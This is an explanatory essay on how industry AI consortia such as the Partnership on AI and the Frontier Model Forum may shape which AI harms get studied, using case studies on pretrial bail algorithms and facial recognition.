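# How industry consortia shaped which AI harms were studied and funded

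## What industry consortia are and how they can steer research

An industry consortium is a standing body that several companies found, govern or mainly fund to work on a shared problem. The largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have been setting up consortia since 2016. These consortia write guidance on building and releasing AI systems, design tests, pass information between competitors and pay outside researchers to study risks. Some also admit civil society groups, universities or media organisations as members, which makes them multistakeholder bodies.

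The shared problem, in these cases, is harm that the members' own products may cause. These harms range from a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match to a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon, and no organisation has the staff or money to study them all. The people who choose which ones to study often work for companies that would lose money from some of the findings.

| Body | Founded | Founders | Legal form | Declared subject |
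|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others | US charity, 501(c)(3) | Best practices for AI, and its influence on people and society |
| MLCommons | 2020 | Google, Intel, Nvidia and other companies, with university researchers | Non-profit association | Shared tests and datasets for machine learning |
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | US trade association, 501(c)(6) | Safety and security of frontier models |
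| AI Safety Fund | 2023 | The Forum's founders, with philanthropic donors | Grant fund | Outside research on the safety of frontier models |
| Coalition for Secure AI | 2024 | Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and others | Project of OASIS Open, a non-profit standards body | Secure design and use of AI systems |

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the best available when it is released. Companies have also formed coalitions on child safety, and there is a plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

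### Charities and trade associations

The numbers in the table come from the US tax code. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, a 501(c)(3) organisation must operate exclusively for exempt purposes such as charity, education or science. It may not serve private interests, make lobbying a substantial part of its work, or take any part in election campaigns. In return, its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

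Trade associations fall under section 501(c)(6), which covers "business leagues". The IRS's *Exemption requirements* state that such an organisation must exist to promote a business interest its members share. Its activities must aim to improve conditions in one or more lines of business, and it must have meaningful support from its members. The listed requirements do not include a cap on lobbying.

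Neither section specifies who sits on the board, and company executives can govern a charity. But a charity director who objects that a project serves the donors can cite the charity's legal purpose. The same objection carries little weight on a trade association's board, because the association exists to serve its members' common interest.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page describes an operating board made up of representatives from the member firms and a budget funded by those firms' fees. It also states that the Forum does not lobby, a policy that its tax status does not require. To bring in outside voices, the founders announced in their 2023 launch text, *Our purpose*, an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to help guide strategy and priorities. A 2024 copy of *Our mission* still promised an advisory board, but the current text mentions only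 the executive director and the operating board.

Charities generally have to report the names of substantial contributors to the IRS, while trade associations only have to keep the names in their own records. This difference matters little for a consortium that publishes its member list, unless one member pays far more than the rest.

### How a consortium can steer research

Agenda capture is the drift of research towards questions that suit its funders. It can happen even if every study is honest. There are at least six points where it can occur between the founding of a consortium and the publication of a study.

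The first way a consortium can steer research is by choosing its members. The opening criterion on a 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page is a proven ability to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. This rule makes sense for a body whose members share technical knowledge, but it also means that no member speaks for the tenants or job applicants whom an algorithm has turned down, and members are less likely to raise harms they haven't encountered themselves.

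Then the founders write a scope statement, which sets out the risks the body covers and sometimes those it excludes. What falls within scope depends heavily on how terms are defined. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. This definition is deliberately broader than the state of the art, but it is still based on capability, so it excludes a face-matching system or an old program that scores defendants for a court, however much damage they do.

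Consortium staff spend their time on the subjects that have working groups. The Frontier Model Forum lists five workstreams in 2026: AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI-Nuclear, AI Security and Frontier Frameworks. A workstream provides meetings and people whose job is to produce papers on its subject, while work on other subjects has to wait until someone volunteers.

If a consortium publishes only what every member accepts, each member has a veto. If ten members each had a one-in-ten chance of objecting to a topic, and decided independently, the topic would survive about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Real objections are not independent, because companies that sell the same product tend to dislike the same questions, and so they repeatedly veto the same topics. Threats from criminals or hostile states embarrass no member in particular, so research on them is less likely to be vetoed.

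Grants extend a consortium's influence to researchers outside its membership. The funder writes the call for proposals and picks the winners, so it can influence research without commenting on the findings. Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, used the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry money can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone in it. Their argument assumes only that researchers use different methods and that the field rewards merit. A company funds researchers whose methods already tend to produce results it likes. They then publish more and advance faster, and their methods spread. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, give the example of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Manufacturers funded only scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe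 and effective, and those scientists often became prominent because of the funding.

Control over access to models and data may be the strongest way for companies to steer AI research, because they own what researchers need. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a joint study of Meta's platforms during the 2020 US election. The two academics who led it already had ties to Meta. They could choose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data-sharing project, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The study's independent rapporteur called this "independence by permission", though the experiment could not have happened without Meta's permission. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want companies and universities kept apart, because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and brings their ideas into products.

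### Evidence from other industries

The broadest survey of whether sponsors shift research agendas is a 2018 scoping review, which maps existing research without pooling it into one estimate. Alice Fabbri, Lisa Bero and colleagues searched three databases up to September 2017 and included 36 articles. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry favoured work on products, processes or activities that could be sold. Seven drew on internal company documents, which revealed strategies for reshaping whole fields around topics that supported the companies' legal and policy positions. The other ten used surveys and interviews, in which researchers were generally aware that sponsorship could influence their priorities. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) records Bero telling a workshop that the resulting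 agendas rarely align with public health.

The nineteen comparisons are the largest group but also the easiest to explain away. A company has good reason to pay for research on its own products, and data from a single point in time cannot show what the researchers would have done without the money. The internal documents are much better evidence of purpose, but companies seldom release such files unless a court makes them, so this part of the record probably overrepresents the worst offenders.

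A separate study by Fabbri and colleagues, summarised in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, found that 40 per cent of research projects sponsored by the food industry dealt with physical inactivity as a health risk, and 10 per cent with highly processed food. Exercise does affect health, and the individual studies may all be right. In *Industrial Distraction*, O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) use the title phrase for funded research that is accurate and often of high quality but still misleads people about something important.

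*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites several analyses that found commercial ties had not significantly shifted academic research agendas, and others that found they had. It also points out that the surveys and interviews on both sides have a weakness, since researchers may not notice outside influences on their own choice of subject.

Social media research is a closer comparison to AI. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, collected 295 papers from seven leading journals and searched public records for the authors' ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. In 49 per cent of the papers, at least one author had a tie recent enough to need disclosing under the journal's rules, but only 20 per cent of the papers made any tie visible. Ties were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation and sparse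 in work on platform dynamics, where harm from a platform's design would be most likely to show up. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cannot tell whether the companies changed what these researchers wanted to study or picked researchers who already wanted to study users. The effect on the balance of published research is much the same either way, though the difference matters for judging the researchers.

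### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares the conduct of large technology companies with that of tobacco companies, which left the fullest record of an industry managing science. In 1954, as reports linked smoking to lung cancer and demand fell, the tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in over 400 newspapers and created a research committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council had awarded more than $130 million in grants and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Distinguished scientists advised it, and much of the work was sound, but most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually controlled the funding. They refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or smoking is dangerous, and looked instead for other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping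 birds as pets. At a 1990 liability trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

The list served as legitimation, which in a consortium is the credibility a company gains from the presence of independent members, whether or not they have influence. Abdalla and Abdalla also see legitimation in the Partnership on AI. Rodrigo Ochigame wrote in 2019 that the membership of MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union in the partnership "practically ends up serving a legitimating function".

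Abdalla and Abdalla examined the published CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto to see how far large technology companies' funding reached. Of the professors who had written on AI ethics since 2015, 33 gave enough information to classify, and 19 of them (58 per cent) had at some point received funding directly from one of these companies. Counting graduate funding and past jobs raised the figure to 32 of 33. The same share of AI professors in general at these universities had received direct funding (48 of 83), so the companies' money was spread across the field, and there is no sign in these figures that they singled out ethicists.

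The tobacco analogy has obvious weaknesses, most of which Abdalla and Abdalla concede. They chose tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes, because early readers could not see how funding might sway peer-reviewed research. They do not claim that technology companies intend to distort scholarship; historians know what the tobacco companies intended only because litigation made their internal files public. Most people think technology, unlike cigarettes, has done more good than harm, and it is far harder to trace damage to a recommendation algorithm than a death to smoking. Critical research on AI may also be nearly impossible without the technology companies' cooperation.

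Another difference is that the tobacco council moved research money away from its members' product, while a group of AI developers that studies whether chatbots help people build weapons is studying a potentially very serious hazard of its members' product. If there is a parallel, it would be that research on one real hazard of the product crowds out research on another.

### From research to policy

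A skewed research agenda can lead to regulatory capture, where a regulator or a rule comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024: two with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them European. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

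Wei and colleagues counted how many of 17 interviews raised each channel of industry influence as important. Agenda-setting came up in 15, lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, control of information in 9, and the status of industry figures and influence over the media in 7 each. One AI ethics researcher complained that the attention on text and image generators lets police, military and surveillance uses go ignored. Another interviewee thought "industry consensus" was the biggest channel because governments so often defer to it. A consortium is one way to produce that consensus.

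These counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. The interviewees had also just looked at a list of possible mechanisms, which may have prompted some of their answers. Most of them did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

### Telling capture from a narrow remit

Every organisation leaves most subjects alone, so a gap in an agenda proves little. Four questions help in judging one.

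1. Who decides? The votes that count are those on topics and on publication, and the members with logos on the website may not have them.
2. Who pays, and on what terms? A body with five years of unrestricted money can afford an unwelcome report more easily than one whose members renew their fees each year.
3. Do the members sell the thing behind an omitted harm? If none of them does, the silence probably has a duller cause.
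4. Did an output change what members did? If a company follows a guideline at some cost to itself, the consortium has achieved something, whoever funded it. A guideline that describes what every member was already doing has achieved much less.

A consortium's agenda may also be narrow for innocent reasons, each of which predicts something one can check. For example, its members may lack expertise, since people who train language models often know little about labour economics or housing law. But they may know little about virology either, so a consortium that brings in biologists while citing a lack of expertise on labour or housing has chosen which expertise to seek.

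Competition law restricts what rivals may agree about prices, output and products, so cautious lawyers will want joint work to stay technical. This could well explain why a consortium never asks its members to withdraw a product, but it is a poor explanation for not commissioning a public study of the product's effects, because such a study seldom requires anyone to share commercial secrets.

A consortium that needs consensus may drop a topic because its members honestly disagree about the facts or the method. Minutes and early drafts would show who objected, on what grounds, and whether the objectors were the companies with sales at stake. A consortium that leaves a harm to others as a division of labour should be able to name them, and they should have roughly comparable funding and access. A university group that cannot get access to the models does not meet that standard.

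The strongest evidence would be a change over time. If a consortium drops a topic soon after a large member starts selling the product concerned, and the consortium's staff and rules have stayed the same, expertise and competition law explain little of the change. Lists of rejected grant proposals would also help. Historians of tobacco have such records, but for AI consortia the public has mostly membership lists, scope statements, grant announcements and publications. A judgement therefore usually has to rest on comparing the topics a consortium took up with those that researchers without company money chose to study.

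## The Partnership on AI and bail algorithms, 2016 to 2019

The Partnership on AI is the oldest of these consortia, and some of its members' private emails about it have become public. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in September 2016, and DeepMind, Google's London research laboratory, also took part. In April 2019 the Partnership published its first research report, a severe critique of software that helps judges decide whom to jail before trial. A few months earlier, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, a member organisation, had seen the Partnership's staff draft a much gentler text on the same software. The researcher came to believe that the Partnership helped companies avoid binding law.

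### Board seats and money

In a press release reprinted by TelecomTV as *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the founding companies promised money and research support, a board with equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members, and no lobbying. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft promised a "fiercely independent" organisation, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, but the companies did not disclose how much they had pledged. The leaders listed at the launch in Conn's *Partnership on AI* (2016) all worked for the founding companies. Horvitz and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind were co-chairs.

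Outsiders joined the board in January 2017. In a statement quoted in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017), the Partnership named six independent trustees:

- Dario Amodei of OpenAI
- Subbarao Kambhampati of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence
- Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley
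- Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)
- Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation
- Jason Furman, an economist at the Peterson Institute

The independent trustees had the same voting rights as the six company trustees, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple, OpenAI Join 'Partnership On AI' Consortium*. Apple was the sixth company, and SiliconANGLE reported that it gained the right to appoint a trustee in exchange for its backing. OpenAI counted as independent because it was then a non-profit, even though it was building its own AI systems.

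The even split does not seem to have lasted. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a page that collects the charity's tax filings, lists six company directors and six outsiders for 2017. For 2018 it lists the same six company directors but only three outsiders: Rose, Sears and Furman. The lists may have gaps, since Rose is missing in 2019 and back in 2020. But if the 2018 list is right, company employees held two-thirds of the seats in the year the staff drafted their text on bail. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, the Partnership classed all ten of its voting directors as independent, but on that form independence depends on directors' financial dealings with the charity, not on who employs them.

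| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $7.5 million | $0.8 million | $6.6 million |
| 2018 | $10.2 million | $3.0 million | $13.9 million |
| 2019 | $6.1 million | $7.2 million | $12.8 million |

Virtually all the revenue in these filings came from contributions. According to a profile on the donation platform Benevity, *Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society*, the six companies gave multi-year grants at the start. The Partnership's later *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists membership dues from for-profit partners, along with contributions and grants from foundations. The public figures do not break down revenue by donor, so the founders' share is unknown. At the end of 2018 the Partnership had enough reserves to cover nearly two years of spending at its 2019 rate, so it could probably have operated for a while after losing a displeased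 sponsor's funding.

Membership grew much faster than the board. In May 2017 the Partnership announced 22 new members, 14 of them non-profits. These included Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, and Upturn, which works on technology and justice. Terah Lyons, a former White House adviser on AI policy, became the first executive director that October. By November 2018 the Partnership had more than 80 members, according to Fortune's *Here's Why Members of This AI Partnership With Google and Facebook*. By the following spring, more than half were non-profits. They could join working groups and comment on drafts, but most had no seat on the board.

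### How the Partnership chose its subjects

The Partnership organised its work under "thematic pillars". There were seven in May 2017, by the count in Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*. The Partnership's *Letter from the Founding Executive Director* (2020) came with a list of six:

- fairness, transparency and accountability
- safety-critical AI
- social and societal influences
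- AI, labour and the economy
- collaboration between people and AI systems
- AI and social good

Almost any harm from AI fits under one of these headings, so the scope statement ruled out very little. The staff narrowed the choice later, giving priority to projects that were timely, drew on the partners' particular perspectives and could have an impact. In an August 2019 interview with VentureBeat, Lyons said the Partnership also considered whether it could contribute something that no other institution could. These criteria are sensible, but they could justify nearly any choice.

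Working groups did much of the Partnership's early work. One covered fairness, transparency and accountability, and by mid-2018 another was quietly discussing AI-generated media with social media platforms and news organisations. Other early projects covered labour and collaboration between people and machines. Another was a public database of AI failures, which Lyons hoped to release in early 2019. The Partnership also published recommendations for easing visa rules for AI specialists. Easier visas may well help research, and they also help companies competing for scarce engineers.

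The board may have been interested in criminal justice from early on. Its guests at a 2017 retreat in Chicago included the journalist Julia Angwin, who had led an investigation of racial disparities in criminal risk scores, and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who had co-written a mathematical paper on whether such scores can be fair.

### How pretrial risk assessment works

After police arrest someone in the United States, a court decides whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. Under cash bail, defendants can often go home if they pay a deposit, so poor people stay in jail because they can't afford it. Many reformers wanted to replace the deposit with an estimate of risk. The Partnership explained this method in its April 2019 *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*.

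A developer starts with records of past defendants, including details such as their age, criminal history and questionnaire answers, and whether they missed a court date or were arrested again after release. A statistical model, usually far simpler than a modern chatbot, measures how strongly each detail was associated with those outcomes. The tool then uses a new defendant's details to calculate a score, and usually sorts scores into bands such as low, medium and high.

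Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a serious crime, but no dataset records everyone who has committed one. Developers therefore use arrests or convictions, which also depend on where police patrol, whom they search and what victims report. A US government survey quoted in the report found that victims did not report 52 per cent of violent crimes to the police between 2006 and 2010. Police arrest black Americans for marijuana possession far more often than white Americans, though both groups use the drug at similar rates. Banks report nearly every robbery, but for most other offences, a model trained on arrests partly predicts police behaviour.

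Deleting race from the data does not solve this, because a questionnaire may ask how many of a defendant's friends have been arrested, and the answers will carry much of the same information. Missed court dates are also a poor measure, since a parent without childcare and a defendant who has fled the state look the same in the records. A text message reminder might be enough to get the parent to court.

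There is also a mathematical difficulty. Suppose that police rearrest 500 of 1,000 released defendants in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B. In each group, a tool labels as "high risk" 60 per cent of the defendants whom police later rearrest, and police rearrest 60 per cent of the defendants with that label. By these measures the tool treats the groups alike.

In group A the tool correctly flags 300 people, so it must flag 500 altogether, and 200 of them are false alarms. That is 40 per cent of the 500 people in the group who were not rearrested. In group B it flags 200 people, 120 of them correctly, so the 80 false alarms are 10 per cent of the 800 who were not rearrested. Among people who were not rearrested, those in group A are four times as likely to get the damaging label. As long as the rearrest rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, no adjustment can equalise all three measures.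 If heavier policing produced part of the difference in rearrests, the tool's results will reflect that too.

### California's bill and the disputed statement

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 10 in 2018. It abolished cash bail and required every county to use a risk assessment tool. According to EFF, the tool would class each arrested person as a low, medium or high risk of missing court or committing another crime that endangered the public. The Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, had to write rules on using the tools and reducing bias in them.

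The bill divided the reformers. Several of its original co-sponsors came to oppose it, as Human Rights Watch (2018) pointed out in comments to the council on 10 December. Its remaining supporters had argued that the council's rules would fix its faults, so the consultation on the draft rules mattered.

Some of the Partnership's members responded to California's proposed rules in their own names. Human Rights Watch objected that the rules contained no meaningful safeguard against misuse of the tools, and EFF asked for real restrictions. Upturn joined civil rights groups and the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, in a letter of 14 December, *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018). The coalition argued that a tool can show only that a defendant resembles a group with a higher risk, and that a court must still ask whether jail is the only way to bring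 that defendant back for trial or protect the public. In a press release, *Civil Rights, Digital, Community Groups Raise Serious Concerns About California Proposed Rules* (2018), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that the rules could worsen racial disparities.

The Partnership's staff were preparing a collective statement at the same time. Most of what is known about it comes from Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate researcher in Joichi Ito's AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, which had money from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund. Ochigame described the episode in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). In November 2018 the staff asked academic members to contribute, writing that "there is room to impact this legislation". The draft set minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly, but Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded from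 their own research that courts should not use them at all.

Three colleagues objected in internal emails. One wrote that the draft seemed to "validate" risk assessment by presenting its flaws as a technical problem that better datasets could solve. Another feared that an industry-led effort would legitimise the tools. A third wrote, "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI." Ochigame urged Ito to leave the Partnership and help form a rival alliance.

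Ito seems to have agreed with much of the criticism. David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, had sent him a proposal for a self-regulatory organisation, funded by search and social media companies, that would set rules for its members. Ito replied that civil society had too little voice in industry groups. He said of the Partnership, "they water down stuff we try to say", and gave bail risk scores as his example. In January 2019, according to Ochigame, Ito and Suleyman discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing", though both said they had started with better intentions. The Media Lab remained a member of the Partnership. Neither man responded to requests for comment on the article.

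The emails are good evidence of what people at MIT thought, because they were not written for the public. They are weaker evidence of why the staff wrote as they did, because Ochigame quotes only fragments of the draft and no message in which a company asks for a change. Ochigame had also volunteered for a group that wants to abolish prisons, so part of the dispute was about bail policy and would have arisen in a body with no corporate money. The claim that non-profits had no power is too strong, since Rose of the ACLU had a full vote on the board. However, the three outside directors could not have won a vote without support from some of the six company directors.

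### The April 2019 report

The Partnership published its report on 26 April 2019. By then the staff had widened the subject from California to the whole country. Between 30 and 40 member organisations had suggested changes or written parts of the text. It contains ten minimum requirements:

1. The training data must measure what the tool is supposed to predict.
2. Developers must measure and reduce bias in the model.
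3. A tool must not blend different outcomes, such as a missed court date and a new arrest, into one score.
4. Users must be able to understand the predictions and how the tool makes them.
5. Every prediction should come with an estimate of its uncertainty.
6. Judges, lawyers and court staff must have training in the tool's limits.
7. Policymakers must make the policy choices, including how high a score has to be to count as high risk.
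8. Researchers must be able to inspect the design and the training data, and governments must not use tools that developers keep closed as trade secrets.
9. Courts must keep records that let defendants check and challenge their scores.
10. Each jurisdiction must regularly publish independent audits.

Some of these requirements are harder to meet than they sound. On one federal tool with five risk levels, only 35 per cent of defendants at the top level missed court or were rearrested before trial, but a judge might assume that level means a risk of 80 to 100 per cent. To meet the first requirement, a developer would need a second source of evidence on who commits crimes, such as victim surveys, and an accepted way to correct the arrest data with it. The Partnership knew of no tool built this way, and did not believe any existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten requirements.

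The Partnership stated its conclusion on detention more cautiously in its report than in its press release. In the report, it wrote that courts should not use the tools alone to detain anyone, and that an overwhelming majority of the experts it consulted thought the tools unready for detention decisions made without an individual hearing. A court could follow that advice and still give the judge a score at every hearing, much as planned under S.B. 10. In the press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), the Partnership recommended that policymakers either avoid the tools altogether for decisions to incarcerate or find ways to resolve the ten requirements. No tool then met the requirements, so this was close to advising courts to stop using them.

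The members never settled whether a better tool could one day justify detention without a hearing. Peter Eckersley, a Partnership staff member, recalled on his page about the report that the group had agreed on the requirements but not on whether such systems would ever be appropriate. Some experts doubted that anyone could collect good enough data, while others thought a tool might do better than biased judges. The report's advice on what to compare the tools with is less technical than Ochigame's description of the draft suggests. The Partnership told legislatures to compare them with other possible reforms wherever they could, not just with the existing system. For example, court reminders and help with transport may reduce missed hearings without the use of risk scores.

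It is hard to tell how far this goes beyond the draft. Ochigame describes as a "meek concession" a sentence in the statement's final version reporting that many experts think a score alone can never justify detention without an individual hearing. That sentence and the list of topics Ochigame quotes both appear almost word for word in the April press release. Either the staff reused their earlier text, or the "final version" is the April publication itself. In both cases Ochigame, writing eight months after the report came out, leaves out the advice to avoid the tools or meet the requirements, which does not fit the article's portrayal of the Partnership as wanting only technical adjustments.

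Upturn, which had attacked California's draft rules in December, endorsed the report. In the press release, its analyst Logan Koepke said that, to Upturn's knowledge, no US jurisdiction was close to meeting the requirements. The most likely explanation is that the text became tougher between the draft and April, and that objections like those from MIT had some effect. But the Partnership has not shown who asked for which change, and its researcher Alice Xiang declined to tell VentureBeat which organisations had contributed directly.

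### Lyons's defence and the question of sales

"Ethics washing" was already a common charge by the time the report appeared. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger used the phrase in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) to describe companies cultivating ethical debate to put off real regulation. When VentureBeat raised the charge with Lyons that August, she acknowledged that people might see the Partnership as "a fig leaf for industry". She was responding to the general accusation, since Ochigame's article did not appear until four months later.

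Lyons asked critics to judge the Partnership by its work. She said leading AI researchers had created it, not the companies' communications departments, and that changing an industry at scale requires its most powerful firms to sit down with the people with the least power. She also said companies could not veto work on the grounds that it might make them look bad, and that non-profits needed money and other support to take part on fair terms. She conceded that the Partnership had been operating for barely a year and risked looking toothless.

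The researchers' good intentions are weak evidence against agenda capture, which can happen among honest people. The claim about vetoes matters more, but it cannot be tested with the bail report. Ochigame argues that the Partnership was free to criticise pretrial tools because none of its major companies sold them. The report partly supports this. The tools it discusses include COMPAS, from Equivant, and others from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, and the Pretrial Justice Institute, none of which was a founder of the Partnership.

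The founders' lack of sales to protect complicates another part of Ochigame's account, because it is not obvious why anyone would water down a statement about bail on their behalf. Ochigame answers that companies generally prefer rules that require technical adjustments to rules that ban a product. A statement treating bail software as repairable would then set a convenient precedent for products the founders did sell. This is plausible, but it is also plausible that the members simply disagreed, and that staff who needed a text many of them could accept wrote a mild one. The April report included a possible halt among its options, which fits this simpler explanation slightly better.

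Xiang told VentureBeat that the Partnership started with bail because the decisions concern people's liberty and governments make them, so the public has a strong claim to know how the tools work. These are good reasons, but they apply almost as well to the facial recognition software that Amazon and Microsoft were then selling, including to police. Bail was also the subject of a bill and a consultation with a deadline, which may explain why it came first. A product that the Partnership's founders did sell would be a harder test of the organisation. In 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned after concluding that the Partnership had not changed its corporate members' behaviour.

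### The fate of S.B. 10

S.B. 10 never took effect. By January 2019 opponents had collected enough signatures to force a referendum, which suspended the law three months before the Partnership's report came out. Californians rejected the law in November 2020, by about 56 per cent to 44. The bail bond industry, which the law would have put out of business in the state, paid for the referendum campaign. Some civil rights groups opposed the law because of its algorithms. There is no sign that the report changed the result.

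The clearest reaction came from Arnold Ventures, a maker of risk assessment tools. In its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), issued four days after the report, it agreed with the report's principles but continued to argue for validated risk assessments. It evidently saw the requirements as a standard to work towards rather than a reason to stop, which is roughly what the MIT group had feared. The Partnership's own companies had nothing to withdraw or redesign, so the report could not show whether membership would make a company give something up.

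California's courts still use pretrial tools. A separate law, S.B. 36 of 2019, requires each tool to be validated at least every three years and the courts to report its accuracy by gender, race and ethnicity (Judicial Council of California, 2025). These rules resemble the Partnership's tenth requirement, but AI Now had already proposed regular audits of government algorithms in 2018, and no evidence links the law to the Partnership's report. The Judicial Council opposed A.B. 1018, a bill on automated decisions, in a *Senate Floor Alert* (2025), partly because the bill would have taken the tools away from judges.

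## The Partnership on AI and facial recognition in 2020

Bail software was a fairly safe subject for the Partnership because its founders did not sell any. Facial recognition was riskier, since Amazon, Microsoft and IBM all sold it. In February 2020 the Partnership published a guide to the technology without taking a position on whether anyone should use it. Access Now resigned that October, partly because it had concluded that the Partnership would not back a ban.

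### How facial recognition works and where it fails

A facial recognition system predicts whether two images show the same person. It finds a face in a photo and turns it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face's features. It then compares this template with those of known people, whose photos may come from driving licences or police mugshots, and gives each pair a match score. Any pair that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a possible match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more people it should find. The Partnership warned in its guide, *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), that the match score, which some people call a "confidence score", does not measure certainty.

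Verification compares a face with one stored face, as at a passport gate. Identification compares it with every face in a database, which is how police try to identify a suspect from a photo. A false match at the gate may let an impostor through, while a false match in a police search can lead officers to an innocent person.

In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million photos from government databases. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces. In searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, false matches were more common for African American women, though not with every algorithm. The algorithms with the smallest differences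 between groups were also among the most accurate.

People on both sides of the debate used these results. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) that the best algorithms had very small gaps. At one threshold, several had false match rates of 0.003 per cent or less for black or Asian women, against 0.001 per cent for white men. But police databases are large, and at those rates a search of 1.6 million faces would return about 16 false matches for a white man and up to 48 for a black woman. This is a rough estimate, because the rates come from one-to-one tests and police could set a stricter threshold. Privacy SOS, a site run by the ACLU of Massachusetts, countered that NIST had used standardised photos such as mugshots, which are usually much better than stills from a security camera.

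Police were already using facial recognition in 2020. In 2018 the ACLU had revealed that Amazon was selling its system, Rekognition, to police forces (ACLU, 2020). According to an ACLU lawyer, facial recognition had led to the false arrest of several black men by May 2021 (ACLU of Washington, 2021).

### What the explainer covered

The Partnership based its guide on workshops it held with members and other groups between September 2019 and January 2020. Most of the guide explains how matching works. An appendix lists questions to ask about a system, such as whether people consented to the use of their photos, whether accuracy is broken down by group, and how sellers know who their customers are.

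The Partnership did not say which answers to these questions should rule a system out. Ten months earlier, in the bail report, it had set minimum requirements for measuring and reducing bias, but for facial recognition it only asked how developers define, identify and mitigate bias. It described policy recommendations as "out of the scope" and said the text did not represent the views of any member.

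The guide contains no error rates by race or sex, although NIST had published its results two months before. This omission is harder to excuse than the lack of recommendations. Critics and defenders of the technology disagreed about what the figures meant, but both relied on them, and a policymaker would have needed them.

The Partnership also excluded software that guesses a person's sex, age, race or mood from a photo, because such software does not identify anyone. This distinction is standard, but the best-known evidence of bias in Amazon's product came from testing how well it guessed gender. Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji ran such tests on commercial systems, and Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* credits their research with helping to expose the problem. The Partnership did not exclude this software for lack of expertise, since Raji had been a research fellow there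 (*PAI 2019 Annual Report*, 2020).

Civil society members still found the project useful. In the Partnership's launch announcement, *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), Anna Bacciarelli of Amnesty International said the meetings had been critical to Amnesty's own analysis. Access Now called the guide an important contribution and in the same statement asked for "red lines" marking where nobody should develop or use the technology.

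The trade press took a different message from it. Biometric Update's *Lawmakers need schooling on face recognition, say subject-matter experts* opened by claiming that governments' ignorance was producing ill-informed or needlessly harmful laws. The Partnership had not gone that far, but it had stressed that policymakers must understand the technology. It gave the example of San Francisco, which had to amend its ban after accidentally outlawing city employees' iPhones.

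### The companies pause sales

The Partnership's members had conflicting aims on facial recognition. VentureBeat (2020) reported that the ACLU, Amnesty and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported bans in cities, states and Congress. Amazon and Microsoft, also members, were among the best-known vendors. The non-profits were divided too. One of them, the Center for Data Innovation, is affiliated with the think tank that defended the best algorithms.

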